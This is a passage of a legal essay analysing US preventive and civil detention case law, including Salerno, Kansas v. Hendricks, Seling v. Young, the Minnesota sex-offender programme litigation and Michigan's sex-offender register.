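The majority's best reply is that, after classifying the detention as regulatory, it also asked whether the public interest was strong enough to outweigh the detainee's liberty. Marshall was therefore wrong to suggest that it recognised only a right not to be punished before conviction. His example of a curfew on unemployed people would probably fail that test, because nobody would have shown probable cause to believe that a given unemployed person had committed a crime, or proved that this person was dangerous. The example is still a fair criticism of the classification, because a sincere safety purpose would nearly be enough to make the curfew regulatory. The unemployed would then depend on the weighing of interests for protection, and the majority gave no general rule for deciding the outcome.

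Marshall had a more difficult argument about the presumption of innocence. If a court detains a defendant as dangerous and a jury then acquits him, the government cannot keep him in jail on its earlier proof of danger, because it would be imprisoning him for crimes he has not committed, on less proof than a conviction requires. Yet the law considered him equally innocent before the trial, and he may still be just as dangerous. The only change is that the indictment is gone. Marshall concluded that the Act uses an unproved accusation as evidence that the accused will commit other crimes.

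He accepted that a court may detain a defendant before trial if the defendant would otherwise flee or intimidate witnesses, because the power to try someone includes the power to make sure the trial happens. But he argued that detention to prevent unrelated crimes has no connection with the trial, so the charge cannot justify it.

The majority did not directly answer the example of the acquitted defendant. It could most plausibly have answered that the indictment limits the government's power to detain but is not the whole reason for it. Congress may confine detention to a group in which it has found the danger to be greatest, and may end that detention at a fixed point, even if some people outside the group are equally dangerous. The Court gave this answer some support in 1992, when it ruled for Terry Foucha and distinguished *Salerno* partly because the Bail Reform Act strictly limited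 the length of detention, whereas Louisiana's law allowed detention to last indefinitely.

This answer explains why Congress might limit detention to people under indictment, but not why the Constitution should permit detention only after an indictment. If danger alone is enough, the government could detain people it has never charged. Otherwise, the accusation must supply part of the justification, even though nobody has proved it. The majority avoided this choice by ruling only on people under indictment.

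Justice Stevens saw the same problem but thought the government might be able to detain someone briefly if it were virtually certain that the person would otherwise kill a group of innocent people. In such an emergency, he thought, it should make no difference whether the person had been charged with, convicted of or acquitted of something else. He found it unrealistic to suppose that Salerno and Cafaro became dangerous enough to detain only when a grand jury indicted them. His position is more consistent than the majority's, but it would not necessarily lead to less detention, because it rules out treating an indictment as a sign of danger but could allow the government to detain people who face no charge.

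Both dissenters also doubted that the Court should have heard the case. A jury had convicted Salerno of other crimes in November 1986, and a judge had sentenced him to 100 years in prison the following January. The government could have begun to carry out that sentence, but the judge left his bail status unchanged, apparently with the government's consent. The majority held that the Court could still decide the case because the pretrial order remained the legal basis for his confinement. Stevens suspected that the government was more interested in a test case than in protecting anyone from the two men.

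In October 1986 the government agreed to release Cafaro on a $1 million bond, ostensibly for medical treatment. By then he had secretly become an informant. Marshall pointed out that the government had called Cafaro too dangerous to release under any conditions, and that the threat "apparently vanished" once he agreed to cooperate. There may be an innocent explanation, since a man working for investigators has different incentives and is easier to watch. But the episode shows how the government can also use its power to detain people as dangerous to put pressure on them. Such pressure is neither regulation nor punishment, and the majority's test was not designed to detect it.

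### The "carefully limited exception" in practice

The majority's classification relied heavily on the claim that detention under the Act would be short and rare. The time limits did not keep Salerno's own detention short. When the Court issued its decision on 26 May 1987, he had been in custody for fourteen months and was still held under the pretrial order.

The Speedy Trial Act generally requires a federal trial to begin within 70 days of the indictment or the defendant's first appearance, whichever is later. A separate provision sets a 90-day limit for people in detention. But the count excludes time spent on pretrial motions and mental examinations, and any delay that a judge finds serves the interests of justice, for example because a case is complex. A defendant can therefore spend far more than 90 days in jail without a violation of the statute. Federal pretrial detention averaged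 roughly eight months, according to figures from the mid-2010s.

Pretrial detention is also common. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the federal crime data agency, counted 59 per cent of federal defendants as detained before trial in 1995, 76 per cent in 2010 and about three quarters in 2019. Much of the increase to 2010 came from immigration prosecutions, in which judges often detain people because they may leave the country or because immigration officers would take them into custody anyway. The totals also combine detention for flight with detention for danger, and only the latter was at issue in *Salerno*, so they do not measure how many defendants judges find dangerous. Still, release is no longer the usual outcome in federal courts, which is hard to reconcile with the majority's statement that "liberty is the norm".

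The presumption of detention explains part of the gap between the opinion and the practice. Amaryllis Austin, an official in the federal courts' administration, examined cases from 2005 to 2015 in *The Presumption for Detention Statute's Relationship to Release Rates* (2017). She found that the presumption applied to more than 40 per cent of federal defendants, and to nearly all of those facing drug charges. It most affected defendants whom the courts' own risk assessment rated as low risk, since judges usually detained high-risk defendants with or without it. This weakens the argument that the Act is not excessive. The majority praised the Act because it made the government prove that a particular person was dangerous, but in presumption cases the charge counts against release.

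*Salerno* left open when long detention becomes punitive, so a person detained for a long time can still bring an as-applied challenge, which lower courts must decide without a fixed time limit. The Second Circuit considers how long the detention has lasted, how responsible the prosecution is for the delay, how serious the charges are, and how strong the evidence is that the defendant is dangerous or may flee. Shortly before *Salerno*, in *United States v. Gonzales Claudio* (1986), it held that fourteen months in jail, with the trial some way off, violated due process. In 1988 it reached the same conclusion about Filiberto Ojeda Rios, a Puerto Rican militant whom the government had held for 32 months.

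Later detainees had less success. In *United States v. El-Hage* (2000), the same court allowed a detention that it expected to last 30 to 33 months before trial. The court thought that the gravity of the charges against El-Hage, an alleged associate of Osama bin Laden, and the danger he posed outweighed the delay. Ojeda Rios's detention was almost the same length, so length alone cannot explain the different results. If the danger is great enough, a court may regard almost any delay before trial as regulatory, which weakens the time limit in the cases where the government most wants to detain someone.

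Courts can also respond to long pretrial detention without ordering immediate release. By the time *United States v. Briggs* (2012) reached the Second Circuit, the defendant had spent about 26 months in jail awaiting trial on drug charges. The court held that his detention was not yet unconstitutional, but it was troubled by the delay and told the trial judge to start the trial by 1 February 2013 or set reasonable bail.

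## Confinement after a served sentence in Kansas v. Hendricks

Detention under the Bail Reform Act ends when the criminal case does. In 1994 Kansas passed a law allowing the state to confine some people after they had finished their sentences, for as long as they remained dangerous. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law 5–4 in *Hendricks*, which is now the main authority for classifying confinement after a prison term as civil.

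In 1993, 19-year-old Stephanie Schmidt was raped and murdered by a co-worker who had recently served a sentence for rape. Beverly Pearman's law review note *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1998) recounts how Schmidt's parents formed a task force and lobbied for tougher laws on sex offenders. The legislature then passed a package of laws that included the Sexually Violent Predator Act.

### Leroy Hendricks and the 1994 Act

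Hendricks had six convictions for sexual offences against children, the first in 1955 and the last in 1984. A state psychiatric hospital discharged him in 1965 as "safe to be at large", but he abused two more children soon afterwards. He refused treatment during his next prison term. After his parole in 1972 he started a treatment programme, dropped out, and then abused his stepchildren for about four years.

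Hendricks's last conviction was for taking indecent liberties with two thirteen-year-old boys. According to Pearman, prosecutors agreed in a plea deal to drop a third count and not to ask for a longer sentence under the state's habitual criminal law. Hendricks received five to twenty years. He had served nearly ten and was about to move to a halfway house when Kansas petitioned to commit him.

At the commitment trial, Hendricks admitted that he had repeatedly abused children whenever he was free. He agreed that he was a paedophile and was not cured. He said he hoped not to offend again, but that he "can't control the urge" under stress and the only sure way to stop was "to die". Charles Befort, the chief psychologist at the state hospital, predicted that Hendricks would reoffend. A psychiatrist who testified for Hendricks said nobody could predict with any accuracy whether a sex offender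 would be dangerous. The jury unanimously found for the state.

The Act applied to anyone who had been convicted of or charged with a sexually violent offence and who had a "mental abnormality or personality disorder" that made further offences likely. It defined a mental abnormality as an inborn or acquired condition, affecting the emotions or the will, that predisposes someone to such offences strongly enough to make that person a menace to others.

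In its original form, the procedure required the prison to notify the local prosecutor 60 days before a prisoner's release. The prosecutor then had 45 days to decide whether to file a petition. If a judge found probable cause, the prisoner went to a secure facility for evaluation and then had a trial. At trial, the state had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the Constitution requires for civil commitment. The prisoner could cross-examine witnesses, and the state paid for a lawyer and an expert examination if the prisoner could not afford them.

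Anyone who lost at trial went into the custody of the state's Secretary of Social and Rehabilitation Services. The committing court had to review each case once a year. The secretary could authorise a detainee to petition for release at any time, and a detainee could also petition without that permission.

### Danger and something more

The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the Act in *In the Matter of the Care and Treatment of Leroy Hendricks* (1996), holding that substantive due process requires proof of mental illness and that a "mental abnormality" was not the same thing. Befort had testified that Hendricks had no mental illness or personality disorder, only an abnormality as the Act defined it. Because the court decided the case on this ground, it did not consider whether the commitment was a second punishment.

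The U.S. Supreme Court decided whether the confinement was punishment and, separately, whether Kansas had a sufficient reason to take away Hendricks's liberty. Kansas needed such a reason even if the confinement was not punishment. Louisiana had lost *Foucha* because the Court held that danger without mental illness was not a sufficient reason, and the Court did not need to find any punishment to rule that way. In 1975, it had held that a state may not go on confining a mentally ill person who is harmless.

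Justice Thomas, writing for the majority in *Hendricks*, accepted that danger "standing alone, is ordinarily not a sufficient ground" for indefinite commitment. The state must also prove "some additional factor", such as a mental illness or abnormality. He said this limits commitment to people who cannot control their dangerous behaviour and leaves other dangerous people to the criminal law. Kansas met the requirement because psychiatrists recognise paedophilia as a serious disorder and Hendricks had admitted that he could not control his urges. Justice Breyer, who dissented on the question of punishment, agreed that the Act's definition satisfied due process, as did Justices Stevens and Souter. In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the Court required proof of "serious difficulty in controlling behavior" but not of a complete inability, as FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Kansas v. Crane*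 explains.

How much the additional factor protects people depends on who defines it and how the state proves it. Thomas wrote that the term "mental illness" had no "talismanic significance" and that legislatures have the widest latitude where psychiatrists disagree. He also said that Kansas could use past crimes as evidence of the abnormality or of the danger, so the same convictions could support both findings. The Washington State Psychiatric Association had warned the Court about this circularity in a brief that Pearman quotes, predicting that officials would label a pattern of sex offences a personality disorder and then diagnose the disorder from the pattern.

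Hendricks's case did not depend on such reasoning, because he had a recognised diagnosis and his own testimony supported it. But the Act also covered personality disorders, and its preamble said that sexually violent predators generally had "anti-social personality features". Foucha also had an antisocial personality, and in 1992 five justices had found that insufficient to keep him confined. The four *Foucha* dissenters were all in the *Hendricks* majority, and Justice O'Connor joined them to give Kansas its fifth vote. She had also been the fifth vote for Foucha, while insisting on "some medical justification" for holding someone as a mental patient.

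### Why the majority found no punishment

To show that his confinement was punishment, Hendricks needed "the clearest proof" under the *Ward* test. The majority gave its own reasons rather than working through the seven *Mendoza-Martinez* factors, though several of its reasons correspond to those factors.

The Court began with the statute's location. Kansas had placed the Act in its probate code, alongside provisions for the care of mentally ill people, and had called it a "civil commitment procedure". This is good evidence of how the legislature wanted courts to classify the Act, but we learn little from it about the confinement itself, because a legislature can choose its own headings and change its descriptions. The 1994 preamble said that predators had personality features "unamenable to existing mental illness treatment modalities". The version in the Kansas Legislature's *Kansas sexually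 violent predator act* (2024) describes people who are likely to reoffend "if not treated". A court reading the new preamble would find a more medical purpose, even if nothing had changed for the detainees.

Thomas then argued that the Act was not retributive, because it used past crimes only as evidence and did not require a conviction. Kansas could also commit people found not guilty by reason of insanity. This argument is substantial, because a state seeking retribution would have no reason to confine people it regards as blameless. But the Act covered only people who had at least been charged with a sexually violent offence, which excluded a man with the same disorder who had never been charged, no matter how dangerous he was. Breyer accepted that this condition could have a non-punitive explanation, because a past crime is concrete evidence of danger.

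The jury had to find an abnormality but not criminal intent (*scienter*), which the majority thought confirmed that Kansas was not seeking retribution. This adds little, since any law based on a prediction can dispense with proof of past intent. Breyer counted the same factor against Kansas, presumably because a prisoner such as Hendricks came under the Act through a crime of which he had already been convicted.

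Thomas also thought that the legislature could not have meant to deter anyone, because people who cannot control their behaviour are unlikely to respond to a threat of confinement. This may be true of the people Kansas commits, but it does not address general deterrence, which means discouraging other people by example. An offender with ordinary self-control might hear of the Act, not know whether a jury would consider him abnormal, and fear indefinite confinement as much as a long sentence. Kansas benefited both from holding Hendricks criminally responsible in 1984 and from committing him in 1994 because he could not control himself. These positions are in some tension, but they are compatible, since a person can know that an act is wrong and still find the urge extremely hard to resist.

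The majority next considered the conditions of confinement. Kansas had told the Court that people held under the Act lived in essentially the same conditions as other involuntary patients, and nobody claimed that those patients were being punished. Breyer, however, cited testimony that the detainees were in the psychiatric wing of a prison hospital, where staff treated them and ordinary prisoners alike. The state's account, if accurate, was relevant evidence of a civil purpose. But the majority largely accepted that account without verifying it, and conditions can change after a court has ruled.

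Thomas conceded that the Act physically restrained people, but he cited *Salerno* to show that detention is not always punishment. He also pointed to a long history of confining dangerous mentally ill people, including a 1788 New York law on the "furiously mad". If detention to protect the community were always punishment, he argued, every civil commitment would be punishment. This argument rebuts the claim that confinement is punitive by definition, but it does not show that confinement under the Act belonged to the same tradition, because the Kansas legislature had passed the Act for people who did not qualify for ordinary commitment.

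### Duration and yearly review

Hendricks argued that confinement without an end date must be punitive. The majority answered that the length of his confinement depended on its purpose, because Kansas could hold him only until he was no longer dangerous. A criminal sentence, by contrast, usually reflects the seriousness of the crime, so a prisoner who becomes harmless early may still have years to serve. The link to danger therefore distinguishes this confinement from retribution, but it is a less reliable sign that the confinement is civil, because criminal courts also imprison people to stop them from reoffending. Breyer quoted a 1965 decision in which the Court said that this aim "does not make imprisonment any the less punishment".

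The majority added that the confinement was "only potentially indefinite". Under the Act as Thomas described it, a single proceeding could authorise at most one year of confinement. To extend it, a court had to find again, beyond reasonable doubt, that the person met the commitment standard. His description made the yearly review sound like a new trial that Kansas had to win.

The procedure was less generous in practice. In 1998 Pearman explained that the state had to prove its case again only if a judge first found probable cause to release the detainee. The current rule, in the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Examination of mental condition of committed persons*, requires the detainee to show probable cause at a hearing they have no right to attend. The law presumes that detainees who do not take part in the prescribed treatment cannot meet this burden. Even a successful detainee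 moves only to a supervised programme called transitional release. Final discharge comes after a further stage, conditional release, and at least five years without a violation.

Under these rules, a detainee who cannot produce evidence of change may remain confined without the state ever having to prove its case again. This undermines the idea that each commitment expires after a year. The rules do not make the confinement punitive, however, since a state has good reason to release people like Hendricks gradually.

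Hendricks also pointed out that Kansas had borrowed the procedures of a criminal trial, such as the reasonable-doubt standard. The majority replied, as the Court had in *Allen v. Illinois* (1986), that such safeguards do not turn a civil case into a prosecution. Breyer agreed, since careful procedures also help prevent mistakes in civil cases. A contrary rule would discourage states from giving detainees more protection than the Constitution requires.

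### Treatment and the comparison with quarantine

Finally, Hendricks argued that confinement without treatment was disguised punishment. He had some support from the Kansas Supreme Court, which had found that the legislature's main concern was to keep sex offenders away from the public, and had called treatment "incidental, at best" and the Act's provisions for it "somewhat disingenuous".

Thomas thought that this finding had two possible meanings and that Kansas won under either. The state court might have meant that nobody could treat Hendricks's condition. In that case, Thomas wrote, Kansas could still confine him to protect others. He compared Hendricks to a person with an untreatable and highly contagious disease, whom a state can quarantine without any punitive purpose. If civil confinement required treatment, a state would have to release people who were both mentally ill and dangerous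 merely because they could not be treated.

The comparison with contagious patients is persuasive on the narrow point that the lack of a cure does not turn a protective measure into a punishment. But Breyer objected that it did not fit the facts, because Kansas maintained that paedophilia could be treated. He wrote that the state court had found Hendricks "untreated", not untreatable. Timing also weakens the comparison, because health officials isolate a contagious patient when they discover the disease, whereas Kansas waited until Hendricks had almost finished his sentence.

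Alternatively, the state court might have meant that treatment was possible but was not the legislature's main aim. Thomas held that a secondary aim was enough. The Act required the secretary to provide "control, care and treatment", and Hendricks was the first person Kansas committed under it, so it was unsurprising that the programme was not ready. At oral argument the state's lawyer said detainees were now receiving about 31.5 hours of treatment a week. Thomas also cited a state judge who had found, after hearing conflicting testimony, that treatment was taking place.

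Breyer replied that neither statement was part of the record before the Court, and that the testimony before that state judge did not help Kansas anyway. Befort, the programme's acting director, had testified there that detainees were getting "essentially no treatment" and that Hendricks had "wasted ten months". Breyer's account of the evidence is more convincing, since it relies on the person running the programme. But the majority's position did not depend on this dispute. If protecting the public is a sufficient civil purpose, poor treatment at the start is better evidence of bad administration than of an intention to punish.

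Because the majority classified the commitment as civil, Hendricks's double jeopardy and ex post facto claims both failed. Thomas added that the Act was not retroactive in any event, since it based commitment on Hendricks's present condition and future danger.

### Justice Kennedy's warning

Justice Kennedy joined the majority opinion in full, giving Kansas one of the five votes it needed, but he also wrote separately about the risk of combining civil confinement with the criminal process. He acknowledged that the Act might in practice confine people for life, because professionals may be reluctant to predict that a paedophile is safe to release. He accepted that a life sentence might have been appropriate for Hendricks, but he was concerned about which system should make that decision.

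Kennedy's answer depended on the purposes of the civil and criminal systems. Both may incapacitate people (hold them so that they cannot do harm), but "retribution and general deterrence are reserved for the criminal system alone". A state would misuse civil commitment by using it to add punishment after making an "improvident plea bargain". He warned that the Court's precedents would not support civil commitment if it became a mechanism for retribution or general deterrence, or if "mental abnormality" proved too imprecise a category to justify detention.

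The remark about plea bargains was relevant to Hendricks, whose prosecutors had given up a count and the chance of a longer sentence. They could not have been relying on the Act, which did not yet exist. After 1994, however, prosecutors could accept a shorter sentence knowing that the state might seek commitment later. It would be hard to prove that they had done so for a punitive reason. Confinement incapacitates the offender whether or not officials also think he deserves it, and they have every incentive to mention only the danger. Kennedy identified the right limit but did not explain how a detainee could show that a state had crossed it.

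### Justice Breyer's dissent

Breyer accepted that the Act's resemblance to criminal law was not enough to make the confinement punishment, since every civil commitment involves confinement. He looked for features that would distinguish a legislature trying to help dangerous people from one trying to punish them. He reasoned that if a legislature confines someone because of a treatable abnormality, one would expect it to try to treat the abnormality.

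Breyer thought the timing of the Act counted heavily against Kansas. The Act postponed diagnosis and commitment until a few weeks before a prisoner's release, which made sense for preventing the release but not for treating a long-term condition. The legislature had found that the chances of rehabilitating such offenders in prison were poor, yet it left them there for years before commitment. Breyer considered the possible reply that Kansas wanted to be sure offenders served their punishment before treatment began, but he answered that much of the treatment on offer was group therapy, which prisoners could receive during their sentences.

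This argument is stronger against the Act in general than against its use on Hendricks. He had already served nearly ten years when the Act became law, so Kansas could not have used it to treat him sooner. He had previously refused treatment in prison. But the Act also delayed treatment for people who would begin their sentences after 1994, and the legislature could have chosen to treat them earlier.

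Breyer also objected that the Act did not require anyone to consider a less restrictive option, such as a halfway house or supervision after release. He relied on *Bell v. Wolfish*, where the Court had said that ignoring milder methods can indicate an intention to punish. The omission is evidence about the legislature's purpose, even though a judge might well have rejected a halfway house for Hendricks, given his record. Legislators who wanted to restrict liberty no more than safety required would have told judges to consider the alternatives.

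Breyer compared the laws of seventeen states to test whether Kansas needed these features. Kansas was the only one that delayed treatment, did not require consideration of milder options and applied its law to crimes committed before the law passed. Iowa came closest, but its law covered only people convicted from July 1997 onwards. The comparison shows that states could protect the public without Kansas's combination of rules, but it does not prove that Kansas meant to punish, since a legislature may draft a law poorly or want to save money.

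Breyer would have held only that Kansas could not apply the Act to Hendricks, who had committed his crimes before it passed and had received inadequate treatment. He would have let Kansas apply a similar law to future offenders or give them longer sentences. He also left states free to confine people whose condition is truly untreatable. This gives states an awkward incentive to declare a condition untreatable, because admitting that treatment is possible would oblige them to provide it.

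### What limited detention in Salerno and in Hendricks

Thomas cited *Salerno* as support for the Kansas Act, but the two laws restrained the government in different ways.

| | *Salerno* | *Hendricks* |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a crime | A pending charge for a serious offence, with probable cause | A past conviction or charge for a sexually violent offence, even if the sentence is over |
| Proof | Clear and convincing evidence of danger | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of an abnormality or disorder that makes further offences likely |
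| Requirement besides danger | The pending charge | The abnormality or disorder |
| Milder options | The judge must consider them | The Act did not require anyone to consider them |
| End of detention | The end of the criminal case, with statutory time limits before trial | A finding that the person is safe to release |

Kansas gave Hendricks better protection against mistaken detention than federal law gave Salerno, because it had to meet a higher standard of proof and convince a jury. Kansas also avoided part of Justice Marshall's objection in *Salerno*, because it had to show a mental abnormality and did not rely on an unproved accusation to hold Hendricks.

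The Kansas Act had no equivalent of the time limits that had helped persuade the U.S. Supreme Court in *Salerno*. Breyer pointed out that *Salerno* concerned brief detention before a prompt decision on guilt. In 1997, the majority accepted a condition instead of a deadline, under which Kansas had to release Hendricks once he was safe.

A condition of this kind protects a detainee who has some prospect of meeting it. It does much less to protect a person whose disorder nobody can treat, and the majority held that Kansas could confine such a person too. He may remain confined after every yearly review until he dies, although no court has sentenced him to life imprisonment.

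## When practice contradicts the civil label

In *Hendricks*, the majority accepted Kansas's account of a programme that had barely begun. Other detainees have asked courts to judge a civil scheme by its record over many years, and they have mostly lost. Courts have given less weight to how harsh the confinement was than to whether the statute itself made it harsh, and they respond much less to burdens that officials add or fail to remove.

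### Hard labour in Wong Wing

In July 1892, a federal court commissioner in Detroit found that Wong Wing and three other Chinese men were in the country unlawfully. He ordered sixty days' hard labour in the Detroit house of correction, followed by deportation to China. A new Act of Congress allowed up to a year of such labour without a jury trial.

In *Wong Wing v. United States* (1896), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the two parts of this order separately. The government could hold the men while it examined their status and arranged their journey, because it could hardly deport people it had no power to keep in custody. Such detention was "not imprisonment in a legal sense". Hard labour, however, was an "infamous punishment", and Congress could impose it for unlawful residence only after a judicial trial had established guilt. The Court freed the men from the labour but allowed the government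 to detain them for deportation.

The labour did nothing to help deport anyone, and it delayed the men's departure by sixty days. Because the Act authorised the labour, the justices did not have to investigate how the Detroit jail treated its inmates. They also left Congress almost complete control over deportation, including the power to expel people whose "race or habits" it considered undesirable. *Wong Wing* therefore prevents the government from adding an open penalty to civil detention, but it gives little protection to someone whose ordinary detention resembles a prison sentence.

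### Why the Court refused Andre Young a hearing

Washington State passed a commitment law for sexually violent predators in 1990, and Kansas later copied it. Andre Brigham Young had six rape convictions over three decades. The day before he was due to be released from prison, the state petitioned to commit him, and a jury found that he met the law's definition. He went to the Special Commitment Center, which stood inside the perimeter of a larger prison and relied on the prison authorities for food, medical care and security.

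Young said that for seven years he had lived under tighter restrictions than other civil patients, and even than state prisoners. According to him, staff confined residents to their rooms, searched them at random, videotaped therapy sessions and withheld privileges from anyone who refused treatment. The Center had no certified sex-offender therapists. The residents' court-appointed advocate, a psychologist, wrote that he had come to suspect the Center was designed to punish people and confine them for life. Another resident, Richard Turay, had already proved part of this in 1994, when a federal jury found the Center's mental health treatment constitutionally inadequate and a judge ordered improvements.

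The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Young should have a chance to prove that the law was punitive as applied to him. If he succeeded, his confinement would violate the bans on double jeopardy and ex post facto punishment, and he could go free.

In *Seling v. Young* (2001), eight U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to reverse. Justice O'Connor wrote for the majority that once courts have found a law to be civil, it cannot become punitive "as applied" to a single detainee. She relied partly on *Hudson*, in which the Court had told judges to examine a statute on its face. Her main argument was practical. Unlike a fine, confinement "extends over time under conditions that are subject to change", so if every detainee could reopen the question whenever conditions worsened, no court could ever settle whether the law was civil. She also thought Young was trying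 to get around a decision that was not under review, the Washington Supreme Court's 1993 ruling that the law was civil.

O'Connor's argument is persuasive for temporary failures. If a centre loses its therapists for a year, a court should make the state hire more and need not release someone whom a jury has found dangerous. The argument is weaker for failures that last a decade. Courts often decide questions whose answers may change, and Washington's own law required them to reconsider a detainee's danger whenever an annual examination showed sufficient improvement.

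Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, pointed out that the Court had regularly treated conditions of confinement as evidence of a law's purpose and effect. Under the majority's approach, he wrote, conditions could matter only in the first challenge to a statute, when detainees have the least evidence of them. Hendricks's case reached the Court before the Kansas programme had much of a record. Young had years of evidence, but by then the Court considered the classification settled. Stevens noted that Young had been confined for longer after his sentence than during it.

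The majority did not decide whether a court classifying a law for the first time may consider actual conditions of confinement. Stevens wrote in a footnote that, under the decision, detainees might still win if they proved that a law was punitive for everyone confined under it. Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Souter, thought *Hudson* had already ruled out evidence of how officials carry out a law. He would let a federal court reclassify a law only if the state's own courts had interpreted it as permitting punitive treatment. Justice Thomas would not have looked beyond the law's text.

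O'Connor stressed that detainees had other remedies. They could ask state courts to enforce their right to "adequate care and individualized treatment" under Washington's statute. They could also sue officials under section 1983, a federal civil rights statute, as Turay had done. Due process still required the conditions and length of confinement to bear some reasonable relation to its purpose. The first two remedies mainly offered better conditions, and Stevens observed that almost seven years of litigation had achieved little. Due process offered more, because detainees could argue for release if their confinement no longer served its purpose.

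### Minnesota's sex-offender programme

This due process argument faced its most serious test in Minnesota. The Minnesota Sex Offender Program's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) describes the program as "a treatment program, not a prison or correctional facility of any kind". Most of the people it holds have finished prison sentences. Under a 1994 law, a court commits them for an indeterminate period if a county attorney proves by clear and convincing evidence that they meet the criteria for commitment. Kansas must examine its detainees every year, but Minnesota's law did not require regular assessments of whether a person still needed to be there. Detainees had to file their own petitions for transfer or release, and wait six months after one petition ended before filing another.

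A group of detainees sued in 2011, at first without lawyers, and the case became a class action for everyone in the programme. Judge Donovan Frank heard nearly six weeks of evidence in 2015. He found that the programme had admitted about 714 people since 1994, according to the Eighth Circuit's *Karsjens v. Piper* (2017). Three had received a provisional discharge, which allows a person to live in the community under supervision, and nobody had received a full discharge. Treatment had three phases, and the first included no therapy specific to sex offending. The manual allowed new arrivals to start at any phase, but no official could remember anyone starting beyond the first.

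Frank ruled that the law was unconstitutional both on its face and as applied. He wrote that no one had "any realistic hope" of leaving the programme (quoted in Wisconsin State Public Defender, *Federal judge held Minnesota's sexually violent person commitment law is unconstitutional*, 2015). He added that nobody disputed that it still held some people who no longer met the criteria for commitment. The law also set a stricter standard for discharge than for commitment, since the state could commit a person who was highly likely to reoffend, but that person had to be "no longer dangerous" to be discharged. Frank called the scheme a punitive system without the safeguards of criminal justice. He ordered independent evaluations of everyone in the programme, with a special master to monitor compliance.

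The Eighth Circuit reversed in January 2017. It held that Frank had applied the wrong legal tests, but did not reject his findings about how few people had left. Frank had used strict scrutiny, which required Minnesota to show that its law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The appeals court said that the Supreme Court had never recognised a fundamental right to freedom from physical restraint for people who pose a significant danger. The law therefore needed only a rational relationship to a legitimate purpose, and the detainees had to show that it had none. The court thought the petition process satisfied this test because detainees had a right to a lawyer, a hearing and an appeal.

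For the as-applied challenge, the court required the detainees to prove that officials had both violated a fundamental right and acted in a way that shocked the conscience. *Salerno* had presented these as alternatives, but the Eighth Circuit read a 1998 Supreme Court decision about a police chase as requiring both. The court concluded that none of the programme's shortcomings was "egregious, malicious, or sadistic".

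This reasoning is least convincing for the people with the strongest complaint, the detainees who Frank found no longer met the criteria for confinement. The court held that people who pose a significant danger lack a fundamental right, but that description may not fit these detainees. Terry Foucha won in 1992 without showing that anyone had treated him maliciously. If a state holds a harmless person out of inertia, the confinement still has no reasonable relation to its purpose.

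Minnesota's better argument was that detainees who no longer qualified for detention could petition for release. The class had asked for regular reviews and suitable places for people to move to, not for the release of any particular person, which would ordinarily have required a separate habeas corpus petition. This made it easier for the appeals court to treat the absence of discharges as an administrative problem that individual petitions could correct. But a right to petition protects people only if someone decides the petitions promptly and successful petitioners have somewhere to go.

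The Supreme Court declined to hear the case later in 2017. The reversal also affected Missouri, where a federal court had found the state's commitment law unconstitutional as applied. In *Van Orden et al v. Healthlink, Inc. et al*, the court reconsidered its decision "with some reluctance" and ruled for the state.

### Conditions inside the Minnesota facilities

The Minnesota detainees still had claims about conditions in the programme, including shared rooms, inadequate meals, destroyed property and harsh penalties for breaking rules. Frank dismissed these in 2018 because he thought the detainees again had to show conduct that shocked the conscience. In 2021 the Eighth Circuit told him to apply *Bell v. Wolfish* to most of them, because the government may not punish civil detainees or people awaiting trial.

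The new test did not change the outcome. Frank ruled for the state in *Karsjens v. Harpstead* (2022), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. He held that detainees had no right to the least restrictive setting and that he had to defer to officials' judgment about order and security. But he saw "grave flaws" in how the programme carried out the release process, and warned that individual lawsuits would follow if it did not act in time. The Eighth Circuit affirmed his decision in *Karsjens v. Harpstead* (2023). It refused to consider whether the conditions departed from accepted professional standards, because the detainees had raised that argument too late.

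*Bell* suited the state because the state could cite security to explain a shared room, a search or restraints during transport. Security was a much harder explanation to give for why a programme meant to prepare people for release had fully discharged nobody in two decades. That record was the strongest evidence in the case, but the courts had already dealt with it under the 2017 tests, and the detainees could not use it again in their claims about conditions.

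People did begin to leave. *First Unconditional Release from Minnesota's Sex Offender Program* (Prison Legal News) reports that a state judicial panel ordered the release of Eric Terhaar in August 2016, after six years. Minnesota had committed him for sexual acts he carried out between the ages of 10 and 14. The Minnesota Sex Offender Program's *Annual 2021 Performance Report* counts 742 people in the two main facilities at the end of 2021 and another 36 living in the community on provisional discharge. The program's *Client Statistics* (2026) lists 758 people in the facilities and 74 in the community on 7 October 2026. By then, courts had granted 52 full discharges and 160 provisional ones.

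These figures mean that Frank's 2015 description of the programme is no longer accurate. Every full discharge came after his ruling, so the lawsuit may have helped to prompt them even though the detainees lost. But the number of people inside has not fallen, and 138 of them are over 65. The *MSOP Fact Sheet* (2025) from the EndMSOP Coalition, which campaigns to close the programme, lists 28 full discharges and at least 105 deaths by February 2025. The death count comes from the detainees themselves, so it is less certain than the official figures. If it is roughly right, far more people had died in the programme than had been fully discharged.

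### A register that went too far

Sex offenders in Michigan succeeded with a claim that looked weaker than the one in Minnesota, because they were living at home. Michigan created its register in 1994 as a database for the police. It later put the register online and barred most registrants from living, working or loitering within 1,000 feet of a school. A 2011 amendment sorted registrants into tiers by conviction, without assessing how dangerous each person was. Many had to report in person within days of changes as minor as a new email account. Michigan applied these rules to people who had committed their crimes years earlier.

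In *Does v. Snyder* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the later amendments were ex post facto punishment. The court accepted that the legislature had intended a civil law and applied the same factors as *Smith v. Doe*, but it found that Michigan's register did much more than publish information. Its opinion included a map of Grand Rapids showing how much of the city the school zones covered. The court compared the zones to banishment and the reporting duties to parole. It also found little evidence that the register reduced reoffending, and some evidence that such registers might increase it. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the case, and Michigan removed the school zones in 2021.

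The registrants had an advantage over Young and the Minnesota detainees because the burdens they complained about were in the statute itself. Better administration would not have removed Michigan's school zones. The map showed the law's practical effects on registrants as a class, so it did not raise O'Connor's objection that one person's circumstances should not change a law's classification.

The Sixth Circuit also required more of the state. It asked whether there was evidence that the register protected anyone, whereas the Eighth Circuit made the Minnesota detainees disprove any rational connection between the law and public safety. This is partly because the two courts were applying different constitutional rules. Still, it is odd that the people who lost far more liberty received the less demanding review.

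### Immigration detention without a foreseeable end

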